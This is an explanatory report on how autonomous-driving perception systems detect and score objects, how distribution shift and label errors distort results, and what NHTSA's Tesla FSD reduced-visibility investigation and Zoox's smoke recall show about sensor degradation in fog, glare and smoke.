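# Robustness of visual perception in autonomous driving under distribution shift and imperfect labels

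## How a car detects objects, and how its detector is trained and scored

3D object detection means estimating the class of each object around a vehicle, along with a box in metres that gives the object's position, size and heading. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems do this with neural networks, which engineers train on labelled recordings of past drives. A network works best in conditions that resemble those recordings, and it tends to get worse in fog, in a new city or with a different camera. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data in use. A *domain* is a set of conditions that share one data distribution, such as one city or one sensor set. The network also learns the mistakes people made in the labels, and because researchers test detectors against labels of the same kind, such mistakes can distort the test results too.

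### From sensor readings to a planned path

In a tenth of a second, a car's cameras take pictures and its spinning lidar completes a turn, producing a cloud of 3D points. The lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

A camera records colour and brightness in fine detail, but not distance. With a single camera, a detector has to use indirect cues, such as the usual size of cars, to infer that a car is 40 m away. In *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this problem ill-posed because many different arrangements of objects would produce the same picture.

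Lidar measures distance directly. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes a scanner that returned about 120,000 points per turn, each with three coordinates and a reflectance value. Some scanners also record how far the returning pulse has stretched beyond its normal width. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) found that a weak, highly stretched return strongly suggests dust, fog or rain instead of a solid object. Lidar does not record colour, and its points are sparse and thin out with distance. At long range, the detector must infer from a handful of points what an object is and where its hidden far side ends. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives lidar's typical range as 50 to 150 m. Radar reaches 200 to 300 m and measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but its returns are even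 sparser and less precise in position.

Many current detectors therefore combine cameras and lidar. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant approach as merging both streams into one grid that represents the scene from above. PointPillars, a simpler detector that uses only lidar, shows how such a grid becomes boxes. The version that Sun and colleagues trained divides the ground around the car into a 512 by 512 grid of cells, each about 0.33 m wide, and condenses the lidar points in each cell into a few numbers. A convolutional network, a type usually used on images, then processes this grid. At each position, it compares the pattern with a template box (4.73 m long, 2.08 m wide and 1.77 m high for a vehicle) and outputs corrections to the template and a confidence score. The result is a list of boxes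 for that instant.

The next step, tracking, links these lists over time. The same team's tracker discards detections with a confidence below 0.2 and pairs the rest with existing tracks according to how well the boxes overlap. A Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a prediction with a new measurement, then updates each object's position and speed. Each matched detection adds its confidence to the track's score, up to a maximum of 3, and each frame without a match subtracts 0.3. A track at the maximum score can therefore go ten frames, or one second, without a match before its score reaches zero. This design tolerates brief gaps in detection, but it can't track an object that the detector never finds.

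A forecasting module uses the tracks to predict where each road user will go, and these forecasts are the main input to motion planning (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023, *Argoverse 2*). The planner gets its information about road users from the object list. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, sort the possible faults in that list into three groups: wrong state (another car's speed is underestimated), wrong existence (a road user is missing, or the list includes an object that isn't there) and wrong class (a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist).

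### Where the labels come from

During training, a program compares the network's boxes with boxes that people drew on the same recordings, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The labels treated as correct, in both training and scoring, are called the *ground truth*. The network learns what an object is only from these labels, so anything without a box counts as background. Training also requires many boxes. When Sun and colleagues trained PointPillars on a tenth of their training sequences, it scored 29.7 out of 100 for vehicles, compared with 49.8 when they used all of them.

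Annotators commonly draw 3D boxes on the lidar points. A label in Sun and colleagues' dataset consists of seven numbers (three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for heading) and an identifier that follows the object from frame to frame. The box is always upright. The lidar reaches only the near sides of most objects, so annotators have to estimate the rest of the box.

Five public datasets recur in this field:

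- **KITTI** pairs cameras with a 64-beam lidar and comes from daytime drives in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in the autumn of 2011.
- **Cityscapes** contains stereo camera images from 50 cities, mostly German, with 5,000 finely labelled images and no heavy rain or snow, which its makers left out on purpose; *Cityscapes 3D* (2020) later added 3D vehicle boxes drawn from the stereo images alone.
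- **nuScenes** has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, some of them at night or in rain, with six cameras, five radars, one lidar and boxes for 23 classes twice a second.
- **Waymo Open** has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with five lidars, five cameras and about 12 million 3D boxes.
- **Argoverse 2** has 1,000 labelled sequences of 15 seconds from six US cities, with 30 classes and boxes ten times a second.

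Each dataset has its own rules about which objects get a box. In nuScenes, an object qualifies if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. KITTI's annotators labelled only objects within the camera's field of view, although the lidar covered the full circle. In Argoverse 2, objects must be within five metres of the mapped drivable area, so a person standing far back on a lawn gets no box even if the sensors detect them clearly.

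Even careful annotators disagree about some labels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, had 30 images labelled twice by different people, which took more than an hour and a half per image including checks. The two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% excluding areas that either annotator had marked as unclear. According to KITTI's scoring page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, humans did not recognise about 2% of the boxes in its hardest tier, so a detector should not be expected to find more than 98% of them.

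Labelling also costs too much to keep up with the amount of data. *STELLAR* (2026) covers detectors with up to 500 million parameters and a dataset of more than 50 million driving examples, and describes the cost of collecting and labelling data at that scale as prohibitive. *Semi-supervised learning* reduces the labelling cost by training a network on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. Usually a first model, the *teacher*, predicts labels for the unlabelled recordings, and a second model, the *student*, trains on these predictions, which are called *pseudo-labels*. Pseudo-labels are cheap to produce, but they carry over the teacher's mistakes.

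### Turning boxes into a score

Scoring starts by matching the detector's boxes to the labelled objects, which are the ground truth. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) defines three outcomes: a *true positive* is a detection that matches a labelled object, a *false positive* is a detection that matches none, and a *false negative* is a labelled object that no detection matches. The number of each depends on the criterion for a match.

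The older rule uses *intersection over union* (IoU), the space two boxes share divided by the space they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. If a detector gets a box exactly right except for a shift d along a side of length L, the formula reduces to

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

If the predicted box for a 4.5 m long car sits 0.5 m too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 4.0 m of length and together cover 5.0 m, which gives an IoU of 0.8. If the predicted box for a pedestrian is 0.6 m wide and sits 0.2 m to one side, the boxes share 0.4 m of width and together cover 0.8 m, so the IoU is only 0.5. The KITTI and Waymo benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars or vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. The car's box could therefore be almost 0.8 m off and still pass, while the pedestrian's is already at the limit with an error of 0.2 m.

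Small errors also compound. If the same car is 1.8 m wide and its box is 0.2 m off sideways as well as 0.5 m forward, the IoU drops to 0.65 and the match fails, although either offset alone would leave it at 0.8. The prediction then counts as a false positive and the car as a false negative. Hoss gives the example of a detector that finds only the rear end of a truck. That may be the part that matters to the car behind, yet common matching rules can count the detection as a false positive and the truck as a false negative.

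A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the user chooses how much confidence to demand. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), and *recall* is the share of labelled objects found, TP / (TP + FN). A lower threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. *Average precision* (AP) sums up the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

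AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the best precision available at recall r or higher. The mean of AP over all classes is *mAP*.

Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for matching in nuScenes because a small position error on a pedestrian or bicycle can reduce it to zero, which made it impossible to rank camera detectors on those classes. Their rule uses only the distance between box centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and averages AP over the four. The misplaced pedestrian above passes all four thresholds, while the misplaced car fails only the strictest, which requires a distance of less than 0.5 m. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives another reason for the rule: a detector can earn credit for locating an object even when too few lidar points fall on it to show its size. However, a box that is the wrong size or faces backwards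 still counts as a hit.

The *nuScenes detection score* (NDS) brings those qualities back in. For every detection within 2 m of its object, the benchmark measures five errors: position in metres, size as 1 − IoU after aligning the two boxes, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes (such as sitting or standing) as the share the detector gets wrong. It averages each error over the classes and combines the five averages with mAP:

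NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

Two detectors from the same paper show the effect. PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had almost equal mAP (30.5% and 30.4%), but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. Most of the difference comes from their speed estimates, which were off by an average of 0.32 m/s for PointPillars and 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS. Any average error above 1 m/s gets a speed score of zero, so MonoDIS would have had the same NDS with an error of 15 m/s. The two detectors also differed by class. PointPillars had a higher AP on cars (68.4% against 47.8%) but a much lower one on bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%). Bicycles are thin and return few laser points, though MonoDIS had also seen extra examples of rare classes in training.

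None of these scores accounts for where an object is relative to the car's path, so missing a pedestrian on the crossing ahead counts the same as missing one on a far pavement. Hoss points out that a false negative can be harmless if the object is far enough away, while a true positive with a badly wrong speed estimate can be dangerous. A *safety-relevant error* is one that can change what the car does in a way that raises the risk of harm. To capture such errors, some researchers now score detectors by their effect on the planned path.

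AP also barely measures whether the confidence values are accurate, because it depends mainly on their order. *Calibration of confidence* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. For example, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. (Sensor calibration is a separate matter.) A detector could halve all its confidences and keep practically the same AP, but a tracker that discards everything below 0.2 would then lose objects it used to keep.

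### Three kinds of shift, and label error

Here x is what the sensors record and y is the correct label. A domain has an input distribution p(x), a label distribution p(y), and a probability of each label given the input, p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of these changes.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, if a detector trained on KITTI's daytime recordings is used at night, the pixels look different, but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a simpler example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

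*Prior probability shift* changes how often each class occurs but not what its members look like. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. A detector trained in Detroit has seen few examples of them, and its tendency to assign ambiguous objects to more common classes causes more errors in Miami.

*Concept shift* changes the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input calls for a different label. In driving data, the usual cause is a change in the labelling rules. KITTI has separate classes for cars and vans, whereas Waymo Open has a single class for vehicles. The person on the lawn has a box under one dataset's rules but not under Argoverse 2's. A detector cannot infer such a rule change from the sensor data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift,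 since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

*Label error* is a missing, misplaced, wrongly sized or wrongly classified box in the ground truth. The annotator has broken the dataset's labeling rule, whereas in concept shift the rule itself is different. Label error can also occur within a single domain. For example, a later re-annotation of KITTI added pedestrians and cars that had been missing from the start. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats each label as a random draw from p(y | x), which allows its theory to account for label noise. Label error and concept shift are therefore hard to tell apart mathematically, because both affect p(y | x).

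A score makes them even harder to tell apart. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in its home city with a precision of 0.95. In a new city, the test set has 80 labelled pedestrians, and the detector outputs 90 boxes, of which 72 match a label and 18 do not. Recall is still 0.9, but precision has fallen to 0.8. At least four different events would produce these counts.

| Cause | What most of the 18 unmatched boxes are |
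|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Ghosts in road spray, which the training data did not contain |
| Changed class frequencies | Posts and bins, mistaken for people as often as at home, where 360 correct detections outweighed the same 18 mistakes |
| Changed labelling rule | Real people too far from the road to qualify for a box |
| Label error | Real people whom the annotators overlooked |

In the last two rows, the score falls even though the detector is right. Telling the four cases apart requires checking the recordings and the labelling rules, and rechecking the labels.

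Published results are ambiguous in the same way. Caesar and colleagues compared mAP at night with mAP on the whole nuScenes validation set and found relative drops of 55% and 58% for two camera detectors. Darkness probably doesn't explain all of this, because the lidar detector also dropped by 36%, and lidar supplies its own light. Caesar and colleagues note that the night scenes contain very few objects and that poor visibility makes objects harder to label. The gap between the camera and lidar drops, roughly 20 percentage points, is probably a better estimate of how much darkness harms a camera detector than the full 55% or 58%, though still a rough one.

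In Waymo's comparison of cities, Sun and colleagues trained detectors either in San Francisco or in the more suburban Phoenix and Mountain View, and tested each in both places. They used a version of AP that gives more credit for an accurate heading. On pedestrians in San Francisco, the local detector scored 47.6 and the suburban one 29.7, but the suburban training set held only 210,000 pedestrian labels, against 2.0 million for San Francisco, which may explain part of the gap. On pedestrians in the suburbs, the San Francisco detector scored 19.9 and the local one 20.6. The vehicle results are better evidence of a domain gap because the label counts were closer, at 2.9 million and 1.9 million, and the detector trained elsewhere scored about 7 points below the local one in both places.

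All of these comparisons start from a drop in score. When annotators make the same mistake in both the training and test data, such as leaving out certain objects, the score doesn't drop, because the detector learns to leave out those objects too and the test counts each omission as correct.

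## Glare, fog and smoke on the road: the Tesla investigation and the Zoox recall

Crashes on public roads provide evidence about perception that does not depend on a test set's labels, which can be wrong. Since October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but must be supervised by a person in the driver's seat. In July 2026 Zoox, a driverless taxi company, recalled the software on 105 vehicles after one of them drove into smoke at a fire.

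### Nine incidents and one death

NHTSA opened the Tesla case with a notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), that lists four crashes in which a car entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. All four were reported under a federal standing order on crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA estimated that about 2.4 million cars had FSD.

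NHTSA sent a first list of questions in November, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the car cannot clear for itself and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights deal with them.

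By 18 March 2026, when the agency closed this first phase, the count had reached nine incidents, with one death and one injury. The fatal incident involved a pedestrian. According to the closing notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in which the system missed the impairment or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, though not necessarily in all nine incidents, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

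FSD perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the standing order on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. This implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

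The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. The opening notice for this phase, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds newer models and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It raises concerns about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

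On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The letter does not describe the document's findings, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

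Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the questions, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the alerts, to 23 September. The engineering analysis was still open at that point.

Tesla has kept changing the system in the meantime. In November 2026 it began releasing FSD V15, which has a new network architecture and, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026), controls speed better in bad weather. Tesla reports a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations. This figure is not a crash rate, and Tesla has not published the full test data needed to tell how much of the gain applies to fog or glare. V15 still requires a supervising driver.

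### Missing the object and missing the impairment

When a car with FSD drives into fog, the system may fail to detect the vehicle ahead, and it may also fail to detect that its camera images have degraded. The first failure is dangerous in any car, but the second matters just as much in a supervised one, because the driver may not take over without a warning.

The investigation has moved towards the second failure. In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as the system's controls failing to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026 it has alleged that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this wording, a supervised system that sees poorly in fog is not defective on that ground if it detects the problem and warns the driver in time.

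A list of detected objects does not reveal the impairment. The detector returns an empty list when the road is empty, and it may do the same when fog hides a stopped truck. Even well-calibrated confidence values may not help, because the detector assigns them to the boxes it proposes, and it has proposed none for the truck.

Losing a vehicle after detecting it is a slightly different problem. A tracker like the one Sun and colleagues used would keep estimating the lead car's position from its last known motion for up to a second after fog hid it. If the car braked during that second, the estimate would be wrong, and afterwards the tracker would drop the car from its list. FSD's internal design differs from that research system's, so this only illustrates how a brief loss of sight can turn into a missing vehicle.

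To recognise the impairment, software must therefore separately assess the quality of the sensor data. It can look for low contrast across the picture, lane markings that vanish closer to the car than usual, or disagreement between sensors. Each sign is ambiguous. For example, a pale, featureless patch in a camera picture may be fog or the side of a white trailer.

Tesla's degradation detection appears to depend at least partly on machine learning. In the July letter, investigators ask for the size of the training, validation and test sets for each of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many examples in them show fog, glare or airborne dust. They also ask for the classification thresholds and the counts of correct and incorrect results. If the components work as these questions imply, the system meant to detect distribution shift is itself vulnerable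 to it. It may miss a kind of dust cloud that its training examples did not include, or learn from mislabeled examples.

The threshold also involves a trade-off, because raising it reduces false alarms but misses more of the real cases. Suppose that dangerous impairment occurs in one minute of driving out of 10,000, and that the software recognises 90% of such minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. Over 10,000 minutes it would produce about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be justified, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed detections.

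Tesla also made the alert less noticeable in a 2024 update, which changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asked for Tesla's reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who is looking away from the screen needs the sound, though a gentler message might make sense if most alerts were false or trivial.

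An alert also has to come early. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 m every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 m to stop, 42 m before the brakes engage and 55 m after. If the alert sounds 50 m from a stationary obstacle, the car would reach it in 1.8 seconds at that speed, so the driver can start braking but cannot stop in time. NHTSA asks how long the system takes at each stage of this delay: recognising an obscured view after it first appears, deciding whether to stay engaged, alerting the driver and handing over control.

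FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation of FSD, reports Tesla's general position that it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. On that view, a driver who can see fog through the windscreen should take over without an alert. This is partly reasonable, since people can often see a fog bank as well as a camera can. But a driver may not realize that glare has blinded the camera, because a person with sunglasses and a lowered visor may still see the road well.

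Some of Tesla's public statements weaken the argument. The 15 examples in NHTSA's July letter include a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which replied to a post about the system struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked whether each example matches what the system can do, and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA notes in the letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

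### What fog, smoke and glare do to each sensor

Fog droplets affect a camera picture in two ways. They scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it, which lays a bright veil over the scene. In even fog, the object's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and β is the *extinction coefficient*, which measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens a beam of light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance at which 5% remains. Setting e^(−βV) equal to 0.05 gives

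β = ln 20 / V ≈ 3 / V

With a visibility of 50 m, β is therefore about 0.06 per metre. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so a fraction e^(−2βd) of its energy remains. Roughly the same β applies to visible light and lidar's near-infrared light because fog droplets are much larger than the wavelengths of both.

| Distance in fog with 50 m visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Pulse energy left for a lidar, counting only losses in fog |
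|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

The two columns measure different things, so the table doesn't show that a camera sees 20 times better than a lidar at 50 m. The comparison depends on how much loss each sensor can tolerate. On a camera's brightness scale from 0 to 255, a dark car at 20 in front of fog at 200 differs from the fog by 180 steps close up. At 50 m only about nine steps remain, and at 100 m less than half a step, which a picture with whole-number brightness values can't record reliably.

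At 50 m, the dark car is still in the picture as a faint outline. The clear-weather recordings used to train a detector may not include any cars with edges this weak. This is covariate shift, and training on foggy pictures may help. At 100 m, much of the information is gone, and training cannot restore it.

A lidar can detect an echo only if enough of the pulse's energy returns to stand out from background noise. The returning energy also falls with the square of the distance when a surface fills the whole beam. A lidar that can only just detect a surface at 100 m in clear air would lose it at about 24 m in fog with 50 m visibility. A lidar sensitive enough to detect the same surface at 200 m in clear air would lose it at about 31 m in that fog. Doubling the clear-air range adds only 7 m in the fog, because the exponential loss from fog soon outweighs the inverse-square loss.

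Lidar is also affected by *backscatter*. Droplets near the sensor reflect part of the pulse straight back, and the lidar may record this echo as a solid point a few metres ahead. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, report that distant points weaken or disappear while reflections from particles corrupt nearby ones. A car in fog may therefore detect false objects close by and miss real ones farther away. Backscatter also affects cameras at night, when the car's own headlights light up the fog ahead and obscure the view.

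Smoke follows the same exponential law, but its particles often absorb light as well as scatter it. They are usually smaller than fog droplets, so near-infrared light may pass somewhat more easily than visible light. Smoke is also patchy, which is the greater difficulty for a car. The extinction coefficient can change within a few metres, and the losses add up along the whole path, so a vehicle may have a clear view in one direction and almost none in another, then lose its view completely when the wind changes. Dust behind a truck poses a similar problem.

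Glare from a low sun can saturate part of the image sensor, so that every pixel there reads the maximum value whatever the scene contains. Light scattered inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen also adds a veil of light over a larger area. If the veil is three times as bright as the scene, contrast drops to a quarter. Unlike fog, glare can hide nearby objects, such as a pedestrian 10 m away with the sun directly behind them. It can also start within a fraction of a second, as a car leaves a tunnel or turns towards the sun, which leaves little time to warn the driver.

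On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The phrase seems to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. If so, this could plausibly help, because ordinary image processing compresses the range of brightness for human viewers and can discard small differences that a network might use in very bright or very dark areas.

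Raw readings can't recover detail from a saturated pixel, however, so the camera must also use an exposure short enough to prevent saturation. Light also arrives at random, so a pixel's count of 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%. A 5% contrast stands out from this variation, but a 0.25% contrast does not unless the software averages over many pixels. Photon counting may therefore help substantially with glare and moderate fog, but it cannot make a camera see through dense fog. In the July letter, investigators ask Tesla which cars and software versions have the capability, how far it reduces the effects of glare, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

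Radar would help more in fog than better cameras would. The usual automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, and its signal loses only a few percent of its energy over a 100 m round trip through dense fog. Sun glare does not affect it, and it is best at detecting large metal objects such as vehicles. Radar could also help the car detect a camera failure, for example when radar picks up a vehicle 60 m ahead where the cameras show nothing.

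This does not show that radar would have prevented the Tesla crashes. Radar returns are too sparse to show an object's shape well, and a pedestrian reflects much less of the signal than a car does. Many driver-assistance systems have also ignored some radar echoes from stationary objects, to avoid braking needlessly for bridges, signs and metal covers in the road. Such a system might detect a stopped car in fog but ignore the detection.

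### Detectors in real fog

Public tests in real fog are scarce because fog is hard to record on demand. The best-known dataset is DENSE, also called Seeing Through Fog. It covers more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, recorded with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated near-infrared camera. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which excludes most of the light scattered by nearer fog. Severe weather was still too rare in the dataset to train on, so its makers trained their detector on clear-weather recordings and tested it on fog and snow.

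This design suits the study of distribution shift because the test is the detector's first exposure to fog. It does not fully isolate the effect of fog, however, because a foggy road in one country also differs from a clear road in another in its traffic and surroundings. Similarly, nuScenes' night scenes differ from its day scenes in more than light. Dense fog can also make the detector's score too high. If fog hides a distant car in every recording, the car may not be labeled, and the detector then loses no points for missing it.

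One way to improve detection is to repair the sensor data first. DiffFusion, built by He and colleagues, cleans the camera picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy data into clean data step by step. To save time, it takes ten steps instead of the 1,000 used in training. DiffFusion then finds objects in the cleaned picture and uses their outlines to decide where lidar points are missing. A second network fills in points there, adding more to sparser objects. Finally, the system aligns and combines the camera and lidar data, without assuming that either sensor is always more accurate.

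He and colleagues developed the system on KITTI and on a version of KITTI with simulated weather. They then tested it *zero-shot* on real recordings from DENSE, without training it on that dataset, and report that it generalised. This is stronger evidence than a good result in simulated fog alone, because real fog is uneven and affects each sensor in ways that a simulation may leave out. They also observe that in bad weather, existing systems that combine camera and lidar sometimes perform worse than systems with one sensor, because the two data streams no longer line up.

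DiffFusion adds lidar points only where it has found an object in the camera image, so if fog hides a car from the camera completely, the system will not restore the car's lidar points either. It could also make a false detection more convincing by adding plausible points around it. Such a method is most useful in moderate fog, where the camera still captures a faint outline of the object.

A higher detection score in fog addresses only the first of the two failures. Average precision doesn't measure whether a detector reports that it can't see beyond 30 m. To test for the second failure, researchers would need recordings with measured visibility and would have to check whether and how quickly the system recognises the impairment. NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements of this kind, including the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and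 glare. It also asked for a list of the conditions that FSD cannot recognise.

### A driverless taxi in smoke

Zoox's driverless taxis carry many more sensors than the Teslas, with cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras, which record heat. On 20 June 2026, one of the taxis, with no one on board, came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which emergency crews had not yet closed off with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the taxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker, and the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes. No one was hurt.

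Zoox reviewed its records, found no other event of this kind and decided on 7 July to recall the software. The recall covered 105 vehicles, all of which had the defect because they ran the same software. Before updating the vehicles, the company strengthened its existing measures for keeping them away from active fires. By 15 July, 25 days after the event, it had installed new software on all affected vehicles in public use.

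NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes a defect in which the software may fail to detect heavy smoke and so allow the vehicle to enter an area of low visibility. Radar and thermal cameras may well detect a fire engine through smoke that blocks an ordinary camera's view, but to keep the car out of the smoke, the software must recognise it as a hazard and connect it with an emergency.

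Extra sensors can make this recognition harder in some ways. Lidar returns points from smoke, steam, exhaust and road spray. Developers have good reason to filter out these points, since a car that brakes whenever it detects exhaust endangers the traffic behind it. Sun and colleagues found that stretched, weak returns suggest dust, fog or rain, which offers one way to separate them from solid objects. But if software discards these points, it loses its evidence of smoke. It is unknown whether this happened at Zoox, because the recall report leaves the cause blank.

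| | Tesla FSD | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | A driver supervises | No driver; remote staff can guide the vehicle |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar, thermal cameras |
| Vehicles covered | About 3.2 million | 105 |
| Known incidents | Nine, and six more under analysis | One |
| Harm | One death and one injury | None |
| Regulatory result | Engineering analysis, open in August 2026 | Recall, with new software by 15 July 2026 |

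The difference in speed is partly due to circumstances. Zoox owns and operates all of its vehicles and had a single event to explain, whereas Tesla's cars belong to customers and have several generations of hardware. Zoox also had no driver it could rely on to notice the smoke, so its vehicle had to recognise the impairment and respond without help, at least until it stopped and a remote worker took part.

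### Causes and rates from incident reports

It is meaningless to compare incidents per vehicle for Tesla and Zoox, even though nine among 2.4 million Teslas and one among 105 Zoox vehicles would make Zoox's rate about 2,500 times as high. NHTSA's Tesla figure counts cars equipped with FSD, including those whose owners seldom or never use it, while Zoox's taxis work for many hours a day. The Tesla incidents are also crashes over several years, and the Zoox event would count by that standard only if the vehicle had hit something.

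The incident counts are also too small to give precise rates. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the long-run average over the same amount of driving is about 4 to 17 for a count of nine and 0.03 to 5.6 for a count of one. Zoox's review therefore can't establish whether its one event was a rare accident or the first of several.

The Tesla count is probably also incomplete. The company told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A search for crashes in fog won't find a record that no one has tagged with "fog", a labelling gap similar to a missing bounding box in a training set.

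The gaps could hide the worst cases, those in which the software did not notice that visibility was poor. Tesla would miss these crashes if it relied on the car's own record of degraded visibility to find them, though the available documents do not establish that it did. NHTSA's definition guards against this problem by including crashes where the only evidence of poor visibility is a later assessment or a customer's complaint. However, in 2024 the agency counted a crash if FSD had been active at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, and in 2026 it narrowed this window to 15 seconds.

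Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance that cars with FSD have driven in fog, glare or dust. The mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. Even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate the crash rate in fog, and a fair comparison with human drivers would also require their rate in similar fog.

Incident reports are better evidence about causes. Video and vehicle logs can show whether FSD was active, when an alert appeared and whether the system was tracking the car ahead. A few well-documented crashes prove that a failure can happen on ordinary roads, whatever the system's average score on a benchmark. But the logs can't show what would have happened with radar or an earlier alert. Tesla's estimate of three incidents in nine is a judgement about what would have happened, made by the company whose system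 is under investigation.

Crash records also leave out drives on which the system lost sight of the road but nothing was in the way. The counts of correct and missed alarms that NHTSA requested could fill part of this gap if Tesla collected them on representative drives, but outsiders may not see them. Tesla asked the agency to keep earlier answers on reduced visibility confidential, saying their release would cause substantial competitive harm, and one 2025 response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

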